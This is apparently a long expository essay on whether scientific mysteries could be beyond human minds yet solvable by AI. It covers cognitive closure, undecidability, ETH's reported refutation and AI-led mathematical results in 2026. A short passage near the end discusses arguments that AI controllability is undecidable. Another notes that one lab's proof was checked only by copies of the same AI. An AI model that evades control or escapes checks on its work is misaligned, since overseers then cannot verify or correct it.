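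The comparison with rats has a further weakness. For most of human history nobody had the concept of a prime number, so people 40,000 years ago would have failed Chomsky's maze too. But unlike rats, they could have been taught. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting then and reporting that a creature adapted to slow, medium-sized objects could never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human biology has barely changed since. So the concepts a species has at one time are a poor guide to the concepts it can acquire. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals are like adding machines, which can do only a fixed set of tasks, while humans are more like general-purpose computers.

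Boudry (2019), in *Human intelligence*, reports another objection, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A dog can't work out whether there is a largest prime number, but it can't understand the question either. Humans can understand the questions that Chomsky and McGinn call mysteries, and can refine them. This difference is real, but understanding a question doesn't guarantee being able to answer it. Everyone understands the question of how many hairs Julius Caesar had on the day he died, but nobody will ever answer it, because the evidence is missing. McGinn's imaginary mind lacks a concept instead. Dennett's objection also can't apply to questions that no human has ever thought to ask. Boudry grants that some of these may stay unknown for ever, but adds that nobody can say anything about them.

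The fact that rats have cognitive limits doesn't prove that important science must be beyond us, because we have language and mathematics. But having these tools doesn't show that we can extend our concepts to cover everything. Boudry and colleagues admit this, and expect that if there is a limit, research will get slower and more expensive as science approaches it instead of stopping suddenly.

They also want anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery to show that no possible combination of tools could bring us closer to solving it. This is a demanding standard, but mathematicians have met a similar one for undecidable problems because they had an exact definition of an algorithm. Nobody has a comparable definition of a human mind with its tools, so at present neither side can prove its case.

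The answer also depends on what counts as a tool. Boudry and colleagues include computers, and write that these do "the heavy lifting" in climate science. Suppose an AI system finds a theory that scientists can use but not understand. Boudry and colleagues could count this as humans extending their abilities with a tool, while Tegmark could count the same event as a machine solving what humans cannot. A proof that people can check but not follow would be similar.

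### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Boudry and colleagues and claims that people can explain anything that has an explanation. In a central passage of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), quoted in the forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means that we lack something no tool could supply, Deutsch thinks this amounts to claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which he regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

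The first half of this reply relies on Turing's proof that computers are universal, given enough memory and time. Deutsch thinks brains are universal too. If so, a person could carry out any computation that an AI system performs. It follows, according to the notes to the Christian Transhumanist Association's podcast interview *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, that there is no difference in kind between us and a superintelligent AI.

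The second half of Deutsch's reply assumes what it is meant to prove, because it treats "humans can't explain it" as if it meant "nobody can explain it". McGinn may be wrong, but he isn't appealing to the supernatural. He holds that consciousness has a natural explanation that some other kind of mind might find easy.

Human minds could also be universal in principle but too slow for this to help in practice. The Foresight Institute blog post *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* points out that a person with pencil and paper could work through any AI program step by step, but perhaps a quadrillion times more slowly. At that rate, one second of the machine's work would take the person over 30 million years. On Deutsch's argument, humans are limited by time rather than in principle, but since people live only about 80 years, the result may be the same.

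The post takes its title from Searle's thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules to answer Chinese questions well without understanding them. This raises a problem for Deutsch, because someone who worked through an AI's reasoning by hand might likewise reach the right answer without understanding it. Being able to carry out every computation therefore doesn't guarantee being able to understand every explanation.

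Memory raises a similar problem. One contributor to the discussion in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* objects that a truly universal computer has unlimited memory and will accept any program, whereas a human brain has limited memory and can't be wiped and reloaded. People can store as much as they like on paper, but they can still think about only a few things at once. This limit wouldn't matter if every explanation could be split into parts small enough to understand one at a time, as a long proof can be split into short lemmas. Deutsch's view requires either that every explanation can be split this way or that people can always find a simpler version of those that can't, and the theory of computation doesn't show whether either is true.

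Running a program is also different from finding one. A universal computer runs whatever program someone gives it, but an explainer has to come up with the explanation, and nobody knows what process in the brain does this or what it could never produce. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked Deutsch whether everyone can explain whatever the cleverest people can, given that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey. A defender of Deutsch could say that these adults lack education or interest rather than capacity. That may be true, but it is a psychological claim that a theorem about computers can't establish.

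Chomsky's shorter answer to Deutsch is that "infinite" doesn't mean "limitless". There are infinitely many English sentences, but none of them is Greek, and infinitely many whole numbers, but they don't include all the real numbers. The point is correct, but these examples don't show that machines could understand things humans can't. An English speaker can express in English most of what a Greek speaker says in Greek. There are too many real numbers for each to have its own finite description, but this limits machines as much as people. Chomsky would need an example of a limit that applies only to humans.

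### Faster minds, more minds and better minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking.

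A mind equal to a good physicist but 1,000 times faster would need less than four months to solve a problem that would take the physicist 300 years. It could therefore solve problems that no human lives long enough to solve, at least when they don't depend on experiments, which would still run at their usual speed.

As with Walsh's fast-thinking dog, thinking faster won't give the physicist a concept it could never form. But it is hard to know when a problem requires such a concept. Physicists a thousand years ago had no calculus or curved geometry, and people later invented both. If humans can keep building new concepts out of old ones, as Boudry and colleagues think, then the fast physicist can too, and many problems that seem to require an unreachable concept just need more time. However, the fast physicist would have to work alone, whereas thousands of people developed physics, making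 different mistakes and correcting each other's.

A collective superintelligence could try many approaches at once and divide up work that is too big for one mind. It would therefore overcome the limits of having too few minds, and some of the limits of having too little time. Human science already works this way, though less powerfully. But if all the members of a collective lack the same concepts, adding more members doesn't supply them.

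Only a quality superintelligence could directly solve a problem that is cognitively closed to humans, and only if the problem isn't closed to every mind. If McGinn is right, even a quality superintelligence that formed concepts the way we do, but better, would fail.

Bostrom adds that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to build the other two. Cognitive closure would stop the builders, human or machine, from having certain thoughts, but it wouldn't necessarily stop them from making a machine that has them, because building a mind doesn't require being able to have all its ideas. Evolution produced human minds without understanding anything, and engineers train neural networks that they can't fully explain.

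### What "more intelligent" can mean

The writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, thinks the idea of a machine "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence is not one quantity. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but nobody considers squirrels more intelligent than people. Kelly sees no scientific way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and no single scale on which humans are near the top and AI is about to pass them.

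*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives a more careful version of this argument. It defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments, which is close to Tegmark's definition. Measuring this capacity with a single score would require listing every type of task and weighting each by importance. Another list with different weights would be just as reasonable and could rank the same systems differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities, with occasional mistakes that few people would make. They think this is much more likely than a system that outperforms humans at virtually every intellectual task.

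Tegmark also rejects a single score, and his phrase "in all ways" avoids the need for one. But the phrase makes his claim very demanding, because a single human advantage would make it false, and the more kinds of ability there are, the more ways a machine can fall short.

Kelly doubts that any machine could meet this standard, because engineers always face trade-offs. He notes that over two centuries, different machines have beaten humans at running speed, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats the average person at every physical task. This is good evidence that such a machine is hard to build or not worth building, but not that physics forbids one. Trade-offs apply when the amount of materials and energy is fixed, and a larger system can contain a specialized part for each task and pass the work to the right one.

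To solve a scientific mystery that people can't, a machine only needs to be better than people at whatever that mystery requires. Kelly expects people to invent new kinds of thinking and combine them with their own to solve problems that "our intelligence alone cannot". McGinn similarly says that a bigger brain of the same type wouldn't be enough. For problems beyond human minds, a machine's differences from us may matter more than how far it outscores us on tests that people also take.

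Image recognition provides a small example of such a difference. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet an image-recognition system gives it the wrong label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the systems were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Many people had taken the errors as proof that the systems understood nothing. The study shows that a machine can do a familiar task by using information that people don't consciously perceive. This isn't cognitive closure, because the researchers could detect and study the patterns.

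### What would settle the question

We can't infer from human biology that any particular scientific question is beyond us, or from the universality of computers that none is. We also can't settle by argument alone whether consciousness, or any other open question, is a permanent mystery, because that depends on facts about the answer and about human minds that nobody knows yet.

Evidence could show that a problem is within reach of human minds much more easily than it could show that one is beyond them. If people solve a problem, or understand the solution when a machine explains it, the problem was never beyond them. Suppose instead that a machine produced a theory of consciousness that made correct predictions, and no human could understand it after decades of study. McGinn would have expected this. But the machine might be bad at explaining, the theory might have a simpler form that nobody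 had found, or people might need another century to get used to it, as they did with the idea that the Earth moves.

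## Problems that more intelligence alone cannot solve

Cognitive closure, if it exists, limits one kind of mind, and a differently built mind might escape it. Other limits apply to every reasoner, however intelligent. Mathematicians have proved that some classes of questions have no general method for solving them. They suspect that other classes can be solved only by hopelessly slow methods, although in October 2026 AI models appear to have disproved a famous conjecture of this kind. Intelligence also can't replace evidence that nobody can collect.

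### Questions with no general method

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer every question of a certain kind about what computers do. The best-known version is the *halting problem* of working out whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Running the program isn't enough, because a program still going after a year might stop the next day.

The proof works by contradiction:

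1. Suppose someone has written a program, H, that solves the halting problem. It takes the text of any program and any input, and always correctly prints "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. Use H to write another program, D. It takes the text of a program and runs H to find out what that program would do with its own text as input.
3. D then does the opposite. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs for ever", D stops.
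4. Now give D its own text. If H prints "stops", D runs for ever, and if H prints "runs for ever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

The proof assumes nothing about how H works or who wrote it, so even a superintelligence could not write H. H would have been very useful for settling problems such as Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One can easily write a program that checks these even numbers in order and stops at the first exception, and the conjecture is true if and only if that program never stops.

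This limit probably also applies to machines that aren't ordinary computers. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, defends the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine, the idealised computer in Turing's proof, can compute anything that any physical process can. He argues that quantum mechanics seems to underlie everything, that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. If so, a more intelligent machine can compute things faster but can't compute anything that is uncomputable for us. The thesis isn't a theorem, and it would be false if Penrose's theory of the brain were right, but no known physical process violates it.

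The halting problem also appears in physics. The *spectral gap* of a material is the energy needed to lift it out of its lowest energy state, and it strongly affects how the material behaves at low temperatures. Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, considered an infinite square grid of quantum particles, each interacting only with its neighbours. They showed how to choose the interactions so that the grid's lowest energy state contains a record of a computer running a chosen program. If the program stops, the energy changes, and they arranged for this change to determine whether the grid has a gap. An algorithm that could always tell from the interactions whether there is a gap would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

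Real materials are finite, and the particles in this proof have an enormous number of possible states. A computer could in principle always calculate the energies of a finite grid. But the results may be a poor guide to larger grids, because some of these models appear to have no gap at every size anyone could simulate and then develop one at a larger size.

### Questions that take too long

Many questions do have an algorithm, but it takes too long to run. The standard example is *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether n on/off switches can be set to satisfy every condition on a list. Each condition mentions at most three switches, for example "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". Checking one setting of the switches is quick, but there are 2^n settings to try.

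A yes-or-no question belongs to the class P if an algorithm can answer it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. It belongs to NP if every yes answer has a proof that an algorithm can check that quickly. The P versus NP problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, is whether these classes are the same. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook, Leonid Levin and Richard Karp showed that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a problem in NP, would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. That includes finding out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most a given length. If P equals NP, such an algorithm exists, and if it is also fast in practice, finding proofs is not much harder than checking them.

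Most computer scientists think P and NP are different. If they are right, more hardware will not be enough. Each doubling of a computer's speed lets it try every setting of only one more switch in the same time. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter is sixty doublings faster than the brain's heat limit allows, so it could handle only sixty more switches. With 300 switches, it would need about 10^50 seconds to try every setting, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

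Better algorithms help far more. The best ones before 2026 took about 1.31^n steps for n switches. For 300 switches that is roughly 10^35 steps, which Lloyd's kilogram could do in a fraction of a second, but for 1,000 switches it is more than 10^115.

Proving that P and NP differ requires ruling out every possible fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Quanta Magazine's *The Year in Computer Science* (2023) describes fifty years of failed attempts, in which researchers repeatedly proved that their latest approach could never work. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, reject a published proof because it makes an unjustified assumption about all possible algorithms for the problem.

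### The exponential time hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger and more precise limit, the *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH). It states that, for some constant c greater than 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n switches in about 2^(cn) steps. Trying every setting corresponds to c = 1, and the best algorithms before 2026 had reached about 0.39. If ETH is true, better algorithms could keep lowering this number, but not arbitrarily close to zero.

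On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted ETH. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, both models had found their disproofs on 16 October. The primary papers are OpenAI's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false* and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT*. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, summarise the result. For any fixed limit on how many switches a condition can mention, the new algorithms count all the settings that satisfy the conditions, in a number of steps that is at most

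2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where the O allows for a constant multiplier. The exponent is n multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn for every c. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out that a different algorithm for each value of c would have been enough to refute ETH in its original form. The new result is stronger, because one algorithm works for all of them.

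The factor shrinks extremely slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant multiplier, it is still 0.66 for 2^100 switches and 0.13 for 2^10,000.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, describes how the algorithm works. The algorithm converts a 3-SAT problem into a network in which every node is linked to every other node. Each link carries a string of bits, and each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of strings on its links. To count the satisfying settings, the algorithm has to multiply one number from each table for every possible choice of strings, then add up the products.

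Doing this term by term would take far too long. The algorithm instead rewrites part of the sum as simpler sums, some added and some subtracted, each of which is quick to compute in the right order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each extra level squares the number of nodes, which doubles its logarithm, and divides the exponent for each bit by about √2. This produces the √log n in the running time.

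Nobody will run these algorithms. Majdoddin estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm would beat the older methods on general 3-SAT only on problems with more than about 2^(8.6 billion) switches. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. OpenAI's main algorithm tries every setting of the switches unless there are more than 2^(10.9 billion) of them.

Both companies also published their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean confirms that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it proves the right theorem. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than its paper, but still fast enough to refute ETH. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes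 Anthropic's statement that AI models wrote its Lean proof, reviewed it and compared it with the printed proof.

OpenAI recruited Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT to organise an independent human review, and on 28 November Novaknown reported that no human had yet confirmed the result. Brunner and colleagues treat ETH as false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) refers to preprints that "claim to refute" it. Two separate Lean proofs make it very likely that ETH is false, because a reviewer who trusts Lean needs to check only the statement each one proves, not the whole argument.

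The result doesn't settle P versus NP, since the new algorithms are still much too slow to put 3-SAT in P. But it does remove an assumption, ETH, that more than 800 papers relied on, according to an Anthropic estimate cited by Geekweek. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in California, thought about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need re-examination.

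Brunner and colleagues think most of these results will survive almost unchanged. They propose relying on an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990, which they prove is equivalent to saying that 3-SAT takes more than 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for every constant ε above zero. The new algorithms are too slow to violate it. One example is the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point of a flat network exactly once. A 3-SAT problem of size s can be converted into a network with about s² points, so a fast enough round-trip algorithm would solve 3-SAT faster than the conjectures allow. For a network of n points, ETH ruled out algorithms with an exponent that grows more slowly than √n. SH gives a slightly weaker result, ruling out an exponent of n^(1/2−ε). Brunner and colleagues also list weaker conjectures to use in case SH turns out to be false.

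Some supposed barriers are gone. In the cluster editing problem, the aim is to add or remove at most k links so that a network splits into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. For over a decade, the fastest algorithm took about 1.62^k steps, ignoring less important factors. Two researchers conjectured that an algorithm with an exponent growing more slowly than k was possible, but others showed that this would contradict ETH. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now uses the new 3-SAT algorithms to construct one. The speed-up doesn't extend to every hard problem, though. *Monotone Local Search* discusses problems whose solution must form a single connected piece. The natural way of expressing this condition as 3-SAT uses about n log n switches, and the extra switches cancel out the speed-up.

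ETH was plausible because many capable people had failed to find a faster algorithm. Williams, who had publicly doubted it for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*). Turing's proof covers all algorithms, including those nobody has thought of, whereas ETH generalised from known ones. The claim that no intelligence could solve a problem quickly is therefore much weaker when it rests on a conjecture, which P ≠ NP still is.

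AI might also turn some conjectured barriers into proven ones. Proven limits in this field have been weak. For example, researchers couldn't show that circuits for certain natural problems need more than a fixed number of logic gates per bit of input. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Williams and Or Zamir noticed a slightly stronger limit in a long OpenAI preprint on another subject, but nobody has confirmed the limit.

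On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic also published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof passed three independently written proof checkers, though there was no public record of a full human review. VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply P ≠ NP, but Scott Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

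### Chaos and irreducible computation

Some systems are hard to predict even for someone who knows all the laws that govern them. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, which is roughly right for large weather systems. If meteorologists made their measurements 1,000 times more accurate, the error would take about ten more doublings (2^10 is 1,024), or about 20 days, to reach the same size. To forecast a year further ahead, they would need measurements about 10^55 times more accurate.

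The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) that small features of the atmosphere change much faster than large ones, so an error in a small cloud grows quickly and then spreads to larger and larger features. In the standard theory of turbulence, a swirl half the size changes in about 63 per cent of the time. If observing features half as large extends the forecast by one day, the next halving adds only 0.63 days, the next 0.40 days, and so on. Even infinitely many halvings would add only 2.7 days in total.

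With the values Lorenz chose, the prediction limits were about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. There is no fixed limit if the energy of motion falls off too steeply as features get smaller, so his result is a conclusion about a model of the atmosphere and not a theorem like Turing's.

Chaos limits forecasts of particular events more than it limits explanations. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July 2050, but it is easy to predict that the city will be warmer that month than in January. A superintelligence could also change an outcome instead of forecasting it, for example by building a roof to keep people dry.

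The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram describes a related limit that applies even when the starting state is known perfectly. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no calculation can find its outcome much faster than going through its steps one by one. The motion of a single planet around a star is reducible, because a formula gives its position at any future date. Wolfram's favourite candidate for an irreducible process is Rule 30, which acts on a row of black and white cells. In the next row, a cell is black if exactly one of two things is true: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. When the first row has just one black cell, the middle column looks random, and nobody has found a quick way to calculate its billionth cell.

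Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, either. Mathematicians have shown that some computations allow no great shortcut, but Wolfram's broader claim that this irreducibility is common in nature is a conjecture. Where he is right, a more intelligent machine's only advantage over a less intelligent one with the same computing speed would be recognising that it should stop looking for a shortcut.

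### Missing evidence

Cryptography shows that reasoning can't make up for missing information. Suppose someone encrypts a five-letter word by shifting each letter by a separate random amount, uses those shifts only once and then destroys the record of them. The encrypted text could have come from any five-letter word, and it provides no evidence for one word over another. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this method is unbreakable, no matter how intelligent the codebreaker is or how much computing power they have.

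Much of the evidence about the past no longer exists. The surviving texts in Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, contain fewer than 10,000 signs, which may be too few to show which of several decipherments is right. The Earth has also recycled nearly all of the crust from its first half-billion years, along with most traces of how life began.

Other evidence exists, but no one can get to it. Quantum effects of gravity, for example, should become strong at the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10^19 gigaelectronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider collides particles at about 1.4 × 10^4 gigaelectronvolts, about 15 orders of magnitude lower. Its ring is 27 kilometres long. A ring with magnets of the same strength would have to be about 2,500 light years long to reach the Planck energy.

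More intelligence can still help by finding indirect evidence, since people often think evidence is out of reach when they just haven't thought of a way to get it. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within about 25 years, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had shown how to identify elements from the light they give off or absorb, which made it possible to study the composition of stars without collecting a sample.

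### What stands in the way of five mysteries

Scientific mysteries remain unsolved for different reasons. Researchers may know what kind of answer they want but have too many possibilities to search. They may have the right equations but lack the computing power to solve them. They may also lack data or the concepts they need.

The Yang–Mills mass gap is a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The challenge is to prove that the equations define a consistent theory and that the theory has no massless particles. OpenAI has claimed to prove only the first part. Its AI used Tadeusz Balaban's methods from the 1980s, and in a report in Mint, the physicist Edward Witten says that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished that part by the 1990s. He knows of no similar starting point for the mass gap and guesses that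 a proof is "pretty far off". Peter Woit of Columbia University, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the prize's rules explicitly exclude the kind of existence proof OpenAI has produced.

| Mystery | What seems to be missing | Who disputes this |
|---|---|---|
| Yang–Mills mass gap | Concepts. Computer simulations point to a gap, but Witten sees no existing method that could prove it. | Woit, who thinks the existence part is still unsolved as well |
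| Dark matter | Data. Astronomers see the effects of its gravity, but no detector has identified a particle. | Mordehai Milgrom and others, who think the law of gravity is wrong and the obstacle is therefore a concept |
| Quantum gravity | Data at the Planck energy, and probably concepts too. | Many string theorists, who think mathematical consistency can do much of the work, and physicists who propose table-top experiments |
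| Origin of life | Data about the early Earth, and a search through a vast number of possible reactions. | Sara Walker and Lee Cronin, who think science first needs a better theory of what life is |
| Consciousness | Concepts, according to McGinn and Chalmers. | Daniel Dennett, who thought ordinary brain research would leave nothing unexplained |

The middle column is guesswork, because it is hard to know what a solution requires before anyone has found it. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted. They inferred an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they looked for another planet and even named it Vulcan. There was no such planet, and the explanation was Einstein's new theory of gravity. The effects attributed to dark matter could likewise come from unseen matter or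 require a new theory of gravity.

Computing power isn't clearly the main obstacle to any of the five. A machine that only thought faster would help most in the search for reactions that could have started life, and least with dark matter if the detectors need to be bigger or more sensitive.

### What the theorems leave open

Undecidability is a property of a class of questions and doesn't make any particular question in the class unanswerable. For a single yes-or-no question, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" must be correct. The difficulty is finding out which one, and Turing's theorem doesn't rule out doing so.

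In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge solved the halting problem for every Turing machine with five states and two symbols that starts with a blank tape. The longest-running machine that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps. No general method exists, so the collaborators combined enough special methods to cover every machine, and a computer checked the proof.

This approach eventually fails for some individual machines too. Mathematicians have built one with fewer than 1,000 states. If the usual axioms of mathematics are consistent, this machine never stops, but those axioms can't prove it. Cubitt and colleagues showed that some spectral gaps are also undecidable in this sense. A reasoner could settle such cases by adopting stronger axioms, but would need a good reason to trust them.

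When 3-SAT is called hard, this also refers to its worst cases. Engineers who design computer chips routinely solve problems of this type with millions of switches, because their problems have structure that an algorithm can exploit. Even if P and NP are different, most questions scientists care about could be among the easy ones.

Fox makes a similar point about AI systems. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in a 2021 paper that no algorithm can determine in general whether an AI system will stay under control, since such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Fox finds that the theorem often used for such arguments doesn't cover every trait one might want in a machine, so it may be possible to check for some of them. Even if a trait is undecidable, builders could use only machines they can prove are safe.

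The Yang–Mills mass gap is a spectral gap, but it belongs to one family of theories that physicists have studied for seventy years. Nobody has shown that it is undecidable. Physicists have proved that some simpler systems have a gap. In 1987, for example, Ian Affleck, Tom Kennedy, Elliott Lieb and Hal Tasaki proved this for a chain of magnetic atoms, using a proof designed for that model.

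## Open mathematical problems solved with AI in 2026

In 2026 AI systems settled several questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. The first famous one, settled in May, was a conjecture about points in a plane. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics, followed by late November. These results are strong evidence that machines can solve problems that people have so far failed to solve. It is harder to say whether people could ever have solved these problems, and the answer depends on the case.

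### The unit distance conjecture

Suppose you draw n points on a sheet of paper. How many pairs of them can be exactly one centimetre apart? Points spaced a centimetre apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a large grid of one-centimetre squares gives nearly 2n. If the grid spacing is a fifth of a centimetre instead, a point away from the edge is exactly one centimetre from 12 others. Four of these are five steps away along its row or column. The other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, which is also a distance of five steps because 3² + 4² = 5². A large grid with this spacing gives nearly 6n pairs.

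Even finer grids give each point more partners, but the number grows extremely slowly. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In its usual form, the conjecture is that the number of pairs stays below n raised to any fixed exponent above 1, such as n^1.01, once n is large enough.

On 20 May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved this conjecture. There is therefore a fixed exponent above 1 that arrangements of n points can exceed for arbitrarily large n. The model found the disproof while OpenAI was evaluating the model, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which added ten more results in August.

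In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's problems, when it had only found solutions that other people had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI published supporting remarks from Bloom and other mathematicians alongside the new disproof. Bloom's support is more credible than the company's own announcement because he had publicly corrected the earlier claim.

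### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, but nobody had proved that they always give a sensible answer in three dimensions. A fluid that starts out flowing smoothly might concentrate its motion into a smaller and smaller region until, after a finite time, the equations break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its Millennium Prize Problems, and offers the prize for either a proof that the equations never break down or an example in which they do. The official problem statement allows such an example to include a smooth outside force pushing the fluid.

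On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved this forced version. The agents took 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times (2026). On the same day Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working in a personal capacity, posted their own papers showing that certain fluid equations can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force.

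The two sides then argued about how OpenAI had behaved. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Buckmaster accused Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, of pressing him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI says it applied its model to the Millennium problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one of them. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that one academic, who was collaborating with a researcher at Anthropic, raised the possibility that the model had used his unpublished ideas, but OpenAI denies this.

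That last allegation matters for the iceberg claim as well as for the credit, because a model that started from someone else's unpublished ideas would have discovered much less than one that started from the published literature. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing what the model had access to.

OpenAI released the proof both as a paper and in Lean. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two don't match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the paper's, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two proofs. The result therefore probably stands, but the paper's explanation of why it is true may not have been checked by computer.

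Alpöge and Buckmaster returned to the problem on 20 November with a solution that, according to Understanding AI, is stronger than OpenAI's. Few people noticed, because Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

### OpenAI's October release

After Navier–Stokes, OpenAI said that its model had also resolved more than 100 other open problems, but didn't say which. In an open letter, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, warned that companies were using open problems to test their models and might shut down lines of research without producing any understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter. OpenAI also helped set up an independent advisory group of nine mathematicians. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the group urged AI companies to publish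 results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them, and not to use them as marketing.

On 6 October OpenAI published the results as 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 "families". News reports have given the size of the release as 722, 719, 706 and 372, mostly because they were counting different things. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs of it. Families average about two manuscripts each. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, leaving 719, and revised fourteen others (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). Understanding AI reports 706 "significant results" without explaining the figure. It probably counts something similar to manuscripts, since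 the two numbers are so close, and it certainly isn't the number of separate problems solved.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems OpenAI gave to the model |
| 722 | Manuscripts released on 6 October |
| 719 | Manuscripts left after the withdrawals of 7 October |
| 706 | "Significant results", according to Understanding AI |
| 372 | Families of related results |
| 127 | Solved problems that came with Lean code |

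If each family settles one problem, the success rate is 372 out of about 4,000, or roughly 9 per cent. That would be remarkable for problems that specialists had failed to solve, but the true rate could be higher or lower.

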